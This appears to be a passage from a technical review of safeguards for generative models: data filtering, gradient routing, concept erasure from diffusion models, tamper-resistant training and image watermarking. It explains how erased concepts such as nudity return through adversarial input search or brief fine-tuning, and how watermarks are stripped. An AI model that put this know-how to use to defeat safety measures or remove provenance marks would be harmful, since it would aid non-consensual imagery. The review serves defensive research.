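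Absorption gives routing an advantage over filtering, because any harmful example a filter misses becomes ordinary training data. Shilov and colleagues measured the difference by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 of them. Less than 1% of the information had leaked into the permanent group. Leakage fell as models grew, although the largest was still tiny by commercial standards.

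### Routing compared with filtering

The same team then tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the site's own imperfect topic labels. One filter removed only biology articles, while a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each loss of knowledge as the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could have gone without and still matched the filtered model.

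| | Biology filtered out | Biology and related fields filtered out | Routing, then deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Loss in related fields | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Loss in general knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning steps to restore biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

Routing removed the most biology knowledge. It did less damage to related fields than the strict filter, but much more than the narrow one. The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the freed compute to train on other articles, while routing made the model slightly worse at everything else. Restoring biology through fine-tuning took seven times as many steps after routing as after RMU, a method for making a trained model forget a topic. It took no more steps than after strict filtering, so routing did not make the removal more durable than filtering did.

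In earlier work with similar results, Cloud and colleagues found that routing beat filtering when some labels were missing, but that filtering resisted retraining best when all the labels were present. Routing also reduced performance on the text the model was supposed to keep, and balancing routing against that performance took careful tuning. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed just 20 terms related to virology. They tested the model after deletion, a brief repair on ordinary text, and retraining on two passages of hazardous biology, which is a very weak attack. Its error on such material was still 0.18 higher than at first, compared with 0.03 higher for ordinary text.

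*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each layer of the model has a small added module for each subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and in this experiment it also updated the shared core about half the time. A developer can switch the modules on or off in any combination, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. A provider could, for instance, offer the virology module only to approved laboratories.

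With complete labels, the modular method removed about as much unwanted knowledge as filtering did. When the researchers hid half the labels, the filtered model performed as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the compute. The modular model performed as well as one trained with 60%, so it still retained substantial knowledge of those subjects. Both methods removed more as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the largest sizes only once.

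A better filter might narrow the gap. Rathi and Radford corrupted the labels for their token filter and found that even a few extra errors weakened it considerably. They could compensate by lowering the filter's threshold so that it caught nearly all the unwanted tokens, but it then also caught many harmless ones. Larger models relearned much of the harmless material from what remained, although aggressive filtering made models of any given size worse overall. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues compared routing with a token filter set this way, so routing's advantage over the best available filter is unknown.

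For open-weight models, Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the unwanted modules before release. Nobody could then switch them back on, but a user could still retrain the model on the subject. They tested such retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the ability, as with filtering. They also do not know whether the later training that turns a language model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

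No published study appears to have tested gradient routing on a text-to-image model. The closest test used a small network that Cloud and colleagues trained to compress and redraw handwritten digits, storing 0 to 4 in one half of its code and 5 to 9 in the other. A decoder given only the second half could redraw only 5 to 9. Routing could help an image developer whose classifiers overlook many pictures of children, since absorption might draw what the model learns from the missed pictures into the removable part. Even if routing worked perfectly, removing that part would leave a model similar to one trained with a perfect filter. Creţu and colleagues showed with a cartoon character that brief fine-tuning can teach such a model the missing subject.

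### Leaving out a function

A developer can also decide what a model accepts as input. Fake sexual images of private individuals usually start from a photograph, because the model was not trained on images of the person. A service that accepts only text gives users no direct way to supply a photograph. This restriction also prevents legitimate uses, such as restoring an old family portrait or removing a stranger from a holiday picture.

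The best evidence that accepting photographs for editing matters comes from Grok, which produced millions of sexualized images soon after xAI added one-click editing. The timing suggests that the feature made abuse much easier, but the service's other safeguards were also weak, so this case does not isolate the effect of accepting photographs. No controlled study seems to have compared the same image model with and without editing.

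Restricting inputs works best for hosted models, whose developers control what users can upload and can decline to sell personalization. The restriction is much weaker in an open-weight model. Generating an image from text uses the autoencoder's decoder, which expands a latent into pixels, but not its encoder, which compresses photographs, so a developer could withhold the encoder. But if the autoencoder is already public, users can get the encoder elsewhere. Removing pictures of people from the training data does not disable editing either, since OpenAI's filtered version of GLIDE could still fill in parts of existing pictures.

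Developers could also try to keep a model from depicting people by name, either by removing names from captions or by limiting the number of pictures of any one person. Models seem to need hundreds of pictures of a face before they imitate it, so such a limit could work for celebrities. However, that estimate comes from observing existing models, not from testing a limit. This approach would make a model less useful for political satire or history books. It would also do little to protect a classmate or colleague, whose face probably never appeared in the data often enough for the model to learn it. Someone who wants to target them supplies the photographs to personalize the model, and filtering did not hinder personalization in tests by Creţu and colleagues.

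## Removing concepts from a trained model and making the removal last

A developer who finds a problem in a finished model can alter its weights instead of retraining it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, and that the model could still produce nudity. Concept erasure edits the weights of the trained model, so it needs far less computing and nobody can undo it by deleting a separate filter. But in an open-weight model, the removal also has to survive the fine-tuning that users routinely do.

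### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no pictures of it. It uses two copies of the backbone, one frozen and one in training. At each step, the copy in training partly forms an image of the concept. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that image twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt (ε_c) and once with no prompt (ε₀). The code combines the two estimates into a target,

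ε* = ε₀ − η(ε_c − ε₀),

and adjusts the copy in training so that its own estimate for the concept's name moves closer to ε*.

The difference ε_c − ε₀ is the name's contribution to the picture. Ordinary guidance exaggerates this difference, while ESD trains the model to move from ε₀ in the opposite direction, by η times the difference. If ε₀ is 0.1 and ε_c is 0.3 for one number in the latent, and η is 1, the target is 0.1 − 1 × (0.3 − 0.1) = −0.1.

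The target follows from a goal about probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces image x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows concept c. The edited model should produce images in proportion to P(x) / P(c | x)^η, so that an image becomes rarer the more clearly it shows the concept. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the image gives

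∇log P(x) − η(∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)).

A diffusion model's noise estimate is proportional to a gradient of this kind, so replacing each gradient with the matching estimate produces ESD's target.

The effect depends on which weights the developer allows to change. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the backbone. It mainly affects requests that name the concept, so it suits removing a particular artist's style. ESD-u changes all the other layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for removing nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

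The team tested ESD-u with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, and in 134 from the version treated with ESD-u, 83% fewer than the original. ESD-u was more effective than filtering the training data and took a tiny fraction of the computation.

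Erasing one kind of object also made the model worse at drawing others. The team erased ten kinds, one at a time. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but the share for the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns did the most damage, reducing the share for the other objects to 49.4%. Churches were the hardest to erase, because the model often removed the crosses but still drew the buildings. Raising η, the strength of the erasure, from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

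Gandikota and colleagues concluded that erasure made a model's weights safe to distribute, because even users with the weights could not bypass it. Later tests, including some that members of the same team helped run, contradict this.

### Editing the attention weights in one calculation

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that edits a model without further training. UCE changes two kinds of matrix in the cross-attention layers. One turns a word's embedding into a key, which determines which parts of the image the word affects. The other turns the embedding into a value, which determines what the word adds there.

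The developer lists the concepts to erase (E), chooses a replacement for each, and lists concepts to preserve (P). An artist's name might map to "art", and "nudity" to an empty prompt. For an original matrix W₀, UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖².

The first sum runs over the concepts in E, where cᵢ is the embedding of a concept and cᵢ* that of its replacement. The second runs over the concepts in P. The first sum makes the name of an erased concept behave like the replacement, and the second keeps the preserved names working as before. Since this is a least-squares problem, it has an exact solution:

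W = (Σ W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

The calculation takes less than a minute, even for many concepts at once.

The edit also affects concepts on neither list, because W is linear. Suppose an unlisted painter's embedding is exactly halfway between those of an erased painter and a preserved one, and the edit works perfectly for both. W's output for the unlisted painter is then halfway between its outputs for the replacement and the preserved painter, so half of the edit carries over to the unlisted painter.

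UCE did much less damage to other objects than ESD-u. On the same ten objects, recognition of the erased object fell to 2.6%, while recognition of the others stayed at 79.8%, even without a list of concepts to preserve. UCE was weaker on nudity, which it reduced by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The original ESD paper reported 83% for ESD-u, even though both papers used the same prompts and detector. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

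UCE could erase up to 100 artists from a model with little loss of quality. When it erased 500, the model's Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) rose from about 15 to 72, and its pictures no longer matched their prompts well. A developer could use UCE to remove a short list of concepts, but removing every celebrity would probably ruin the model.

How much erasing a concept harms other concepts depends largely on what replaces it. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that mapping every erased concept to the same generic target, such as an empty prompt, harms other concepts unnecessarily. Their method chooses a target for each erased concept to limit this harm. *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps UCE's system of replacements but calculates the new matrices in repeated steps and makes them sparse, with many entries set to zero.

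### Unlearning from pairs of images

ESD and UCE both identify a concept by its name, but the same scene can have many names, and some prompts produce nudity without containing any word for it. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces DUO, a method that trains the model on pictures. DUO leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged and modifies the rest of the backbone through a LoRA.

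A model trained only to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest could forget how to generate women and forests as well as nudity, because nothing in the picture indicates which to remove. Park and colleagues address this by training the model on pairs of unsafe and safe images. To make each pair, they generate an unsafe image with the model, add some noise, and have the model remove the noise while guidance steers it toward a safe version. In the example, the woman would now be dressed, but she and the forest would look roughly the same. About 64 pairs were enough, and adding more made little difference.

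Training then treats the safe image as the preferred one. Let e⁺ and e⁻ be the edited model's squared errors when it estimates the noise in the safe and the unsafe image, and let e₀⁺ and e₀⁻ be the original model's errors. The quantity to minimize is

−log σ(β[(e⁻ − e₀⁻) − (e⁺ − e₀⁺)]) + λ‖ε − ε₀‖²,

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first term falls when the model gets worse at the unsafe image or better at the safe one. Whatever the two images share affects both errors in much the same way and largely cancels out. A larger β makes the term level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the original. In the last term, ε and ε₀ are the edited and original models' estimates for pure noise. Keeping them close preserves the model's general ability to start a picture, and without this term its ordinary images deteriorated badly at the stronger settings.

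DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts to generate nudity in each of Park and colleagues' main adversarial tests, while ordinary images were about as good as before, with a Fréchet inception distance of 13.6 compared with 13.5. Violence was harder to remove. They had to divide it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train a separate LoRA for each and merge them, and more attempts still succeeded than with nudity. They attribute this to violence being more abstract.

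Removing a visual feature from a model can also affect how it draws things that look similar. The team checked whether a model could still draw ketchup and strawberry jam after blood was removed, and found that these pictures changed less than they did with ESD or UCE. The team still warns that removal may degrade pictures of harmless subjects that look very similar to the removed one, and suggests adding pairs that include them.

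The adversarial tests changed only the model's inputs, not its weights. They are good evidence about a hosted model, or a downloaded one that people use unmodified, but they do not measure what happens after fine-tuning.

### Gone, or only harder to reach

Researchers have often recovered concepts that a method had supposedly erased. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing two ways an erasure method can work. Avoidance interferes with guidance, so that the concept's name no longer leads the model to the concept, although the model can still generate it. Destruction makes images of the concept improbable however the model is guided. The two look the same from ordinary prompts, because in both cases the model responds to "a dog" with a picture of something else.

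The team, which included two developers of both ESD and UCE, looked for remaining knowledge of the removed concept by searching automatically for inputs that would bring it back, supplying visual context instead of words, and adding randomness while the image formed. It ran these tests in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 13 harmless concepts, ten of them objects such as parachutes and three art styles.

Three of the methods it compared with ESD and UCE aim to remove concepts more thoroughly. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to be worse at generating the concept. The task-vector method first fine-tunes the model to be better at generating the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model against them. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept, first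 with ordinary prompts and then after the most effective search for inputs that still produce it. The last column gives the share in which the classifier recognized unrelated concepts, and higher is better there.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, after search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
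| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

Every method appears to work with ordinary prompts. After the search, however, the concepts UCE had erased returned in most images, so UCE had mainly disconnected each concept's name from what the model had learned about it. UCE does little damage to other subjects because it leaves most of what the model learned in place. Gradient ascent and STEREO removed far more, but the model then generated recognizable images of unrelated subjects only about half the time.

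ESD-u falls in between, although it is mathematically designed to destroy the concept. This is likely because its training always supplies the concept's name, so the model learns to avoid the concept when given that name but learns much less about other ways of producing the same image.

No single test settles whether a concept is gone. STEREO held up well against the search for inputs that bring the concept back, but in one of the tests with visual context the erased concept returned in 21.2% of images, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent and 78.0% for the unedited model. Lu and colleagues also tracked what the models generated in place of the erased concept as the edit grew stronger. Models edited with gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one neighboring subject, as one would expect if the prompt still steered generation toward the concept but the model could no longer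 produce it. Models edited with ESD produced a variety of unrelated images, which is consistent with the prompt no longer steering generation toward the concept.

This distinction matters a great deal for a hosted model, because users can change only their inputs. Even completely destroying a concept in an open-weight model would not be enough, because brief fine-tuning can teach a model a subject it has never seen. Lasting removal therefore also requires making the model hard to teach through fine-tuning.

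### Training that anticipates tampering

Some methods try to achieve this by simulating the attack during training. The procedure has two nested loops. The inner loop takes the current weights θ and fine-tunes a temporary copy on some dataset D for k steps. Each step has the form

φ ← φ − α∇L(φ; D),

where φ starts at θ, L is the ordinary training error and α is the step size. Call the result φ(θ, D). The outer loop then adjusts θ itself to minimize

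R(θ) + E_H[R(φ(θ, H))] + λ E_B[L(φ(θ, B); B)].

R measures how well a set of weights produces the unwanted concept, H is a harmful dataset, B is a harmless one, and E is an average over the datasets in the simulation. The first term keeps the concept out of the released model, and the second keeps it out after harmful fine-tuning. The third preserves the model's ability to learn from harmless fine-tuning, so that someone can still teach it to draw the family dog.

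Suppose R is the percentage of requests that produce the concept. One erased model has an R of 5% at release and 70% after the simulated attack, while another has 8% and 30%. Ordinary erasure minimizes only R at release, so the first model is better by that measure. The two-level objective adds both values, so the second model is better, with a total of 38 compared with 75.

Optimizing the second term takes a lot of computation and memory, because the software must trace how a small change in θ affects the attacked model through every inner step. By the chain rule, this means multiplying k matrices of the form I − α∇²L, each with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, such a matrix is too large to store, and the usual methods that avoid storing it still need a record of the whole inner run. Developers therefore simulate short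 attacks or use approximations.

ResAlign, published in 2025, uses an approximation known as a Moreau envelope, according to Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *Erased but Recoverable*. In general form, it replaces the inner run with a single problem: find the weights φ that minimize

L(φ; D) + ‖φ − θ‖² / 2γ.

The second part penalizes distance from the starting point, which has a similar effect to limiting the number of fine-tuning steps. A larger γ corresponds to a longer run. At the solution, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so ∇L(φ; D) = (θ − φ)/γ. ResAlign can use this equation to calculate how φ responds to a change in θ without recording the steps between them. It also varies the configuration of the simulated fine-tuning so that the protection does not depend on a single one.

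*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) arranges the weights so that relearning a removed concept damages related harmless concepts that the model retains. A model relearning nudity might, for example, lose its ability to draw people, which the attacker's images require. However, an honest user whose data resembles the forbidden material, such as a figure-drawing teacher, could also wreck the model by fine-tuning it. GIFT (2025) disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful concepts while training it to keep safe ones, and reportedly withstands up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning.

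*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an earlier use of this idea, the 2023 method IMMA, which changes the weights in advance to make unauthorized personalization fail. This goal is closer to what a private individual needs, because someone making a fake of a classmate has to teach the model the classmate's face as well as nudity. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) instead proposes training the model to memorize substitutes for the removed content, which made that content harder to relearn in the paper's own tests.

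### What harmless fine-tuning does to erased models

Li and colleagues retested several erasure methods, including ResAlign, in November 2026. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then personalized each model in the ordinary way, training it for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog. The table gives the share of prompts for which a detector then found nudity in the generated images. It includes Co-Erasing, which uses both text and images, and SHACE, the team's own method.

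| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

A developer who tested only the released model would have ranked Co-Erasing among the best methods, but it lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on a few pictures of a dog. ResAlign was less effective at release but hardly changed after fine-tuning, which is good evidence that anticipating fine-tuning helps prevent accidental loss of the protection. Such loss matters because fine-tuning is common. The model-sharing site Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRAs in 2024 alone, as Kamachee and colleagues note.

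ResAlign was less consistent when the erased concept was guns. After personalization on the dog, its failure rate under adversarial prompts rose from 36% to 56%. When Li and colleagues used pictures of a person instead, the rate fell to 22%, and with a vase it fell to 24%. There is no obvious reason why learning a vase should make a model safer, so much of this variation may be chance. Many of the rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of about 50 prompts, where one image changes the rate by two percentage points.

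Li and colleagues also have a stake in the results, because they are promoting a rival to the methods they retested. Their detector counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so some of the failures were probably people in sandals or swimwear. This inflates the rates for every method, but it does not explain why one method's rate rose from 12% to 77% while another's stayed at 38%.

During ordinary fine-tuning, the output of some attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, barely changes. Li and colleagues found that when an erased model is fine-tuned, the output of these stable heads ends up closer to the original model's than the output of other heads does. Fine-tuning could therefore undo an erasure stored in the stable heads, so SHACE freezes the 30 most stable ones and lets the erasure change only the remaining weights.

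The team's control experiment only partly supports this explanation. With no heads frozen, fine-tuning raised the failure rate for guns under adversarial prompts by 40 percentage points. Freezing the 30 most stable heads limited the rise to 6 points, but freezing 30 random heads limited it to 8, and freezing the 30 least stable limited it to 10. Most of the durability seems to come from freezing some heads, regardless of which ones. Choosing the most stable heads mainly gave a lower failure rate before fine-tuning, 10% compared with 34% for random heads.

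Harmless fine-tuning also has to keep working, and it did. Models treated with ResAlign or SHACE learned the dog about as well as the untreated model. They also learned to depict a particular person almost as well, with similarity scores of 0.710 and 0.716, compared with 0.720. This is useful to someone making a family storybook, but it also means that people can still train these models to depict a victim of targeted fakes. The victim's protection depends entirely on whether nudity stays erased.

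### What a number of steps shows

Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor other methods of this type can guarantee resistance to someone who deliberately retrains a model on the erased concept. They fine-tuned erased models only on unrelated subjects, for at most 600 steps. GIFT's 2,500 steps would be a longer run, but the number of steps alone doesn't determine how much fine-tuning changes a model. A run of 2,500 steps processes 2,500 pictures at one per step, or 80,000 at 32 per step. Larger steps also move the weights further, and fine-tuning all the weights gives an attacker more freedom than training a small LoRA.

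The two-level objective has a deeper limitation. It minimizes an average over the attacks in the simulation, while the safety of a published model depends on the best attack that anyone tries afterwards. For any set of attacks A,

max_A R(φ_A) ≥ E_A[R(φ_A)],

and the real attacker can also choose attacks outside the set. The developer has to commit to the weights first, and the attacker can then try other data, a longer run or a different method until something works. There is also a risk that the outer loop learns to make the first k steps unproductive without removing much of the underlying ability. Such a model would pass every test of length k and fail soon afterwards.

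If each step takes one second, 2,500 steps take about 42 minutes. A thousand times as many steps would still take only about a month, far short of the roughly 20 years that Creţu and colleagues suggest as a goal. Even the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models withstood would cost an attacker less than $100, and pornography is much easier to collect than expert texts on dangerous biology.

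A more useful test would set the attacker's budget in money or hours instead of training steps. Testers who did not design the defense would choose the data and the method, and continue until they restored the concept or ran out of budget. They would also fine-tune a model that had never learned the concept. If the protected model relearns the concept at least as fast as that model learns it, the defense is no better than good data filtering, which brief fine-tuning can undo.

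Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can reduce harm by adding friction, even when they can't stop everyone. This is the strongest argument for the present methods. Someone who downloads a model out of curiosity may give up after an hour of failed attempts, and an artist's harmless LoRA will not accidentally restore nudity for everyone who uses it. The argument is weaker if an unprotected model of similar quality is already available. Nobody needs to attack an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 while the original can still be downloaded, so a developer has to apply erasure before the first release, as Park and colleagues advise.

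### Newer image and video models

Most of this evidence comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, and some of the methods do not transfer to newer designs. Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching, in which the network estimates the direction from noise toward an image instead of the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD is incompatible with it for this reason. The problem may be ESD's particular target more than its basic idea, because directions can be added and subtracted just as noise estimates can. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed targets to erase concepts from flow-matching models.

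UCE should work on any model that has cross-attention with linear key and value matrices. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) selects it as a baseline partly for that reason. MACE, a successor to UCE, can erase up to 100 concepts, but the same paper rules it out for autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, because MACE depends on the denoising process. Park and colleagues used DUO to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 3 without reducing measured image quality.

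The tests of DUO and SHACE do not show whether removal lasts in these newer models. DUO's test on Stable Diffusion 3 did not include fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues tested SHACE only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. Their list of stable heads does not carry over from one model to another, so a developer would have to fine-tune each new model many times to find its stable heads.

Whether erasure lasts matters most for video. Kamachee and colleagues found that a single family of open-weight video models, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual model variants on Civitai and an archive of its content. Durable erasure in the next version of one popular model could therefore affect a large share of the misuse, if the new version is good enough for people to stop using the old one.

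## Marking a model's output so that it can be traced

A watermark helps people trace a model's output but, unlike filtering and erasure, does not limit what the model can produce. The original release of Stable Diffusion included code that added an invisible watermark to each finished image. Like the safety checker, this code was separate from the model, and Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that anyone could disable it with a trivial edit. In an open-weight model, a watermark has a better chance of lasting if the model itself produces it.

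### Marking the training images

In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) hid a mark in a GAN's training images and found that the trained generator reproduced it. The mark, which they call a fingerprint, is a 100-bit string that identifies one model.

The method begins with two small networks. An encoder E hides a fingerprint w in an image x, and a decoder D tries to read it back. The two train together to minimize

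L_bits(D(E(x, w)), w) + λ‖E(x, w) − x‖²,

where the first term measures reading errors and the second penalizes changes to the image. The developer then chooses one fingerprint, adds it to every training image, and trains the generator in the usual way. The generator probably learns the fingerprint because the discriminator compares its pictures with marked ones, so reproducing the hidden pattern helps a picture pass as real.

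The decoder read at least 98% of the bits correctly from generated images in all but one combination of model and dataset, where it read 93%. Guessing would give 50%. Image quality changed little. In the worst case, the Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better) rose from 45.2 to 49.0. Data hidden with two older methods for JPEG files did not carry over to the generator. Training the generator directly to include the mark worked but raised the FID from 14 to 60.

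Yu and colleagues counted a match when at least 75 of 100 bits agreed, which would happen with a random string about three times in ten million. By that standard, the mark survived JPEG compression down to quality 50 and crops that kept about 45% of the picture. Rounding the model's weights or adding noise to them ruined the images before the mark. Fine-tuning is a harder test because it can change the weights while keeping the images good.

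### A separately marked copy for each recipient

With this method, every new fingerprint requires training another model, which takes three to five days. In *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) instead trained a single generator from which a developer can make a fingerprinted copy in five seconds.

An encoder turns a 128-bit fingerprint c into a list of numbers, E(c). In each layer of the generator, a learned function φ converts that list into scaling factors, one for each channel k of a filter W:

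W̃ᵢⱼₖ = φ(E(c))ₖ · Wᵢⱼₖ.

Before releasing a recipient's copy, the developer multiplies the weights in each channel by that channel's factor. A factor of 1.1, for example, changes a weight of 0.5 to 0.55. The developer keeps the encoder and decoder private, and the recipient's generator has no separate marking step to delete.

Training has four goals. The images must look real, and the decoder must recover the fingerprint. The decoder must also recover the random input behind each image, which keeps the images varied. Copies of the model with different fingerprints must generate the same image from the same random input. Training also needs a large supply of fingerprints. The decoder read only 54% of the bits in new fingerprints correctly after training with 100, little better than chance, but 98.8% after training with 10,000.

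A string of 128 bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Yu and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for reading errors, fingerprints of this length could distinguish about 10³⁸ copies. This estimate is generous, because a detector could easily confuse two fingerprints that differ in only a few bits, but a tiny fraction of that number would be enough for any developer.

The decoder read 99.1% to 99.6% of the mark's bits in generated faces, bedrooms and cats, and the FID rose by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The mark survived compression only down to quality 80 and at first did not survive much cropping. After the team included altered images in training, the decoder could read the mark in crops that kept about 22% of the picture.

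### Stable Signature

The GANs in these experiments produced small pictures of a single subject. Training a text-to-image model from scratch just to mark it would be very expensive, so Fernandez and colleagues modified a finished model instead. Their method, Stable Signature, fine-tunes only the image decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns latents into pixels.

The team first trained a watermark encoder together with an extractor that reads the mark, altering the images in between so that the extractor learned to cope with cropping and compression. They then discarded the watermark encoder, chose a 48-bit signature m, and fine-tuned the image decoder to minimize

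L_bits(m′, m) + λL_image.

Here m′ is the signature that the extractor reads from the decoder's output, and L_image measures how visibly that output differs from the original decoder's. Fine-tuning took about a minute on one GPU and used fewer than 500 images. The backbone does not change, so the same decoder also marks edited and enlarged pictures.

FID did not get worse. The extractor read 99% of the bits in unaltered images, 95% after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 88% after JPEG compression at quality 50. When the model filled in only part of a photograph, the extractor read 89% of the bits, or 76% after cropping. This matters for NCII, which often starts from a real photograph.

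### How many bits must match

A detector needs a threshold τ, the number of matching bits at which it flags an image. Suppose each bit that the extractor reads from an unmarked photograph matches the signature with probability 1/2, like a coin flip. The probability that at least τ of 48 bits match is then

P(M ≥ τ) = Σᵢ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, summed from i = τ to 48.

Of the 2⁴⁸ possible strings (about 2.81 × 10¹⁴), 87,825,941 match the signature in 41 or more places. A threshold of 41 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.2 million. A threshold of 40 would give 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate below one in a million. Out of a billion unmarked images, the detector would wrongly flag about 310. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that the best detector they knew of that worked without a watermark would wrongly flag 10 million of those images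 if it were set to catch half of the generated ones.

Identifying the recipient of a marked copy requires a higher threshold, because the detector compares the image with every recipient's signature. With 1,000 recipients, a threshold of 41 would give a false-positive rate of about 1,000 × 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 3,200. Raising the threshold to 44 lowers the rate for each comparison to 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the total to 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. In a test with 100,000 signatures, the method never named the wrong recipient. It identified the right one for 98% of unaltered images, but for only 40% after combined cropping, brightening and compression.

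Compression and cropping can reduce the number of matching bits below these thresholds. After compression at quality 50, an average of 42 bits match, which is just enough to detect the model but too few to identify one of 1,000 recipients. When someone crops a partly edited photograph, the average is about 36, too low for either.

The calculation also depends on the bits behaving like independent coin flips. The extractor's output did not meet this condition at first, so the team had to correct it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn in *SynthID-Image* that false-positive rates derived from such assumptions can mislead, and they measure theirs on large collections of images instead.

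### Why Google adds its mark afterwards

Gowal and colleagues describe the watermark that Google puts on all its AI-generated images. By October 2025, the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A separate network adds the mark to each finished image, although earlier research had shown how to build a watermark into the image generator itself.

Google chose one external watermark because it runs many models and often replaces them. A single detector can check images from all of them, while built-in marks could require a new detector for each version. Engineers can also update the watermark without changing the model. The disadvantages are a small change to every image and extra computing time, which Google tries to keep below a tenth of the image's generation time.

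The system has an encoder f and a detector g. Training minimizes the detector's average error on marked and unmarked images after random everyday alterations, subject to

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the visible difference between the original and marked images. A larger ε allows a stronger mark that survives more alteration but is easier to see. Adding a longer message, for example to identify the model or user, makes the mark harder to read reliably. Automatic measures of visibility were not dependable enough, so team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side. They aimed for a mark so faint that they could pick out the marked version only about half the time. Black-and-white pictures and plain logos were especially difficult.

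An external mark suits hosted models, because users receive only finished images. In an open-weight release, users could skip the marking step as easily as they skipped Stable Diffusion's original watermark. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible even for a hosted model, and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites one study in which regenerating an image removed such watermarks without reducing the image's quality, and another in which basic alterations weakened SynthID's signal.

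### Identifying a model without a mark

Most open-weight models already in use have no built-in mark, and nobody can add one to downloaded copies. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for traces that a model leaves without being designed to. An investigator needs the weights of the candidate models but no help from their developers.

The method first narrows the search to a family of models that share an autoencoder. It passes the image through each family's autoencoder twice and measures how much the image changes each time, ℓ₁ and then ℓ₂. The signal is the ratio

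r = ℓ₁ / ℓ₂.

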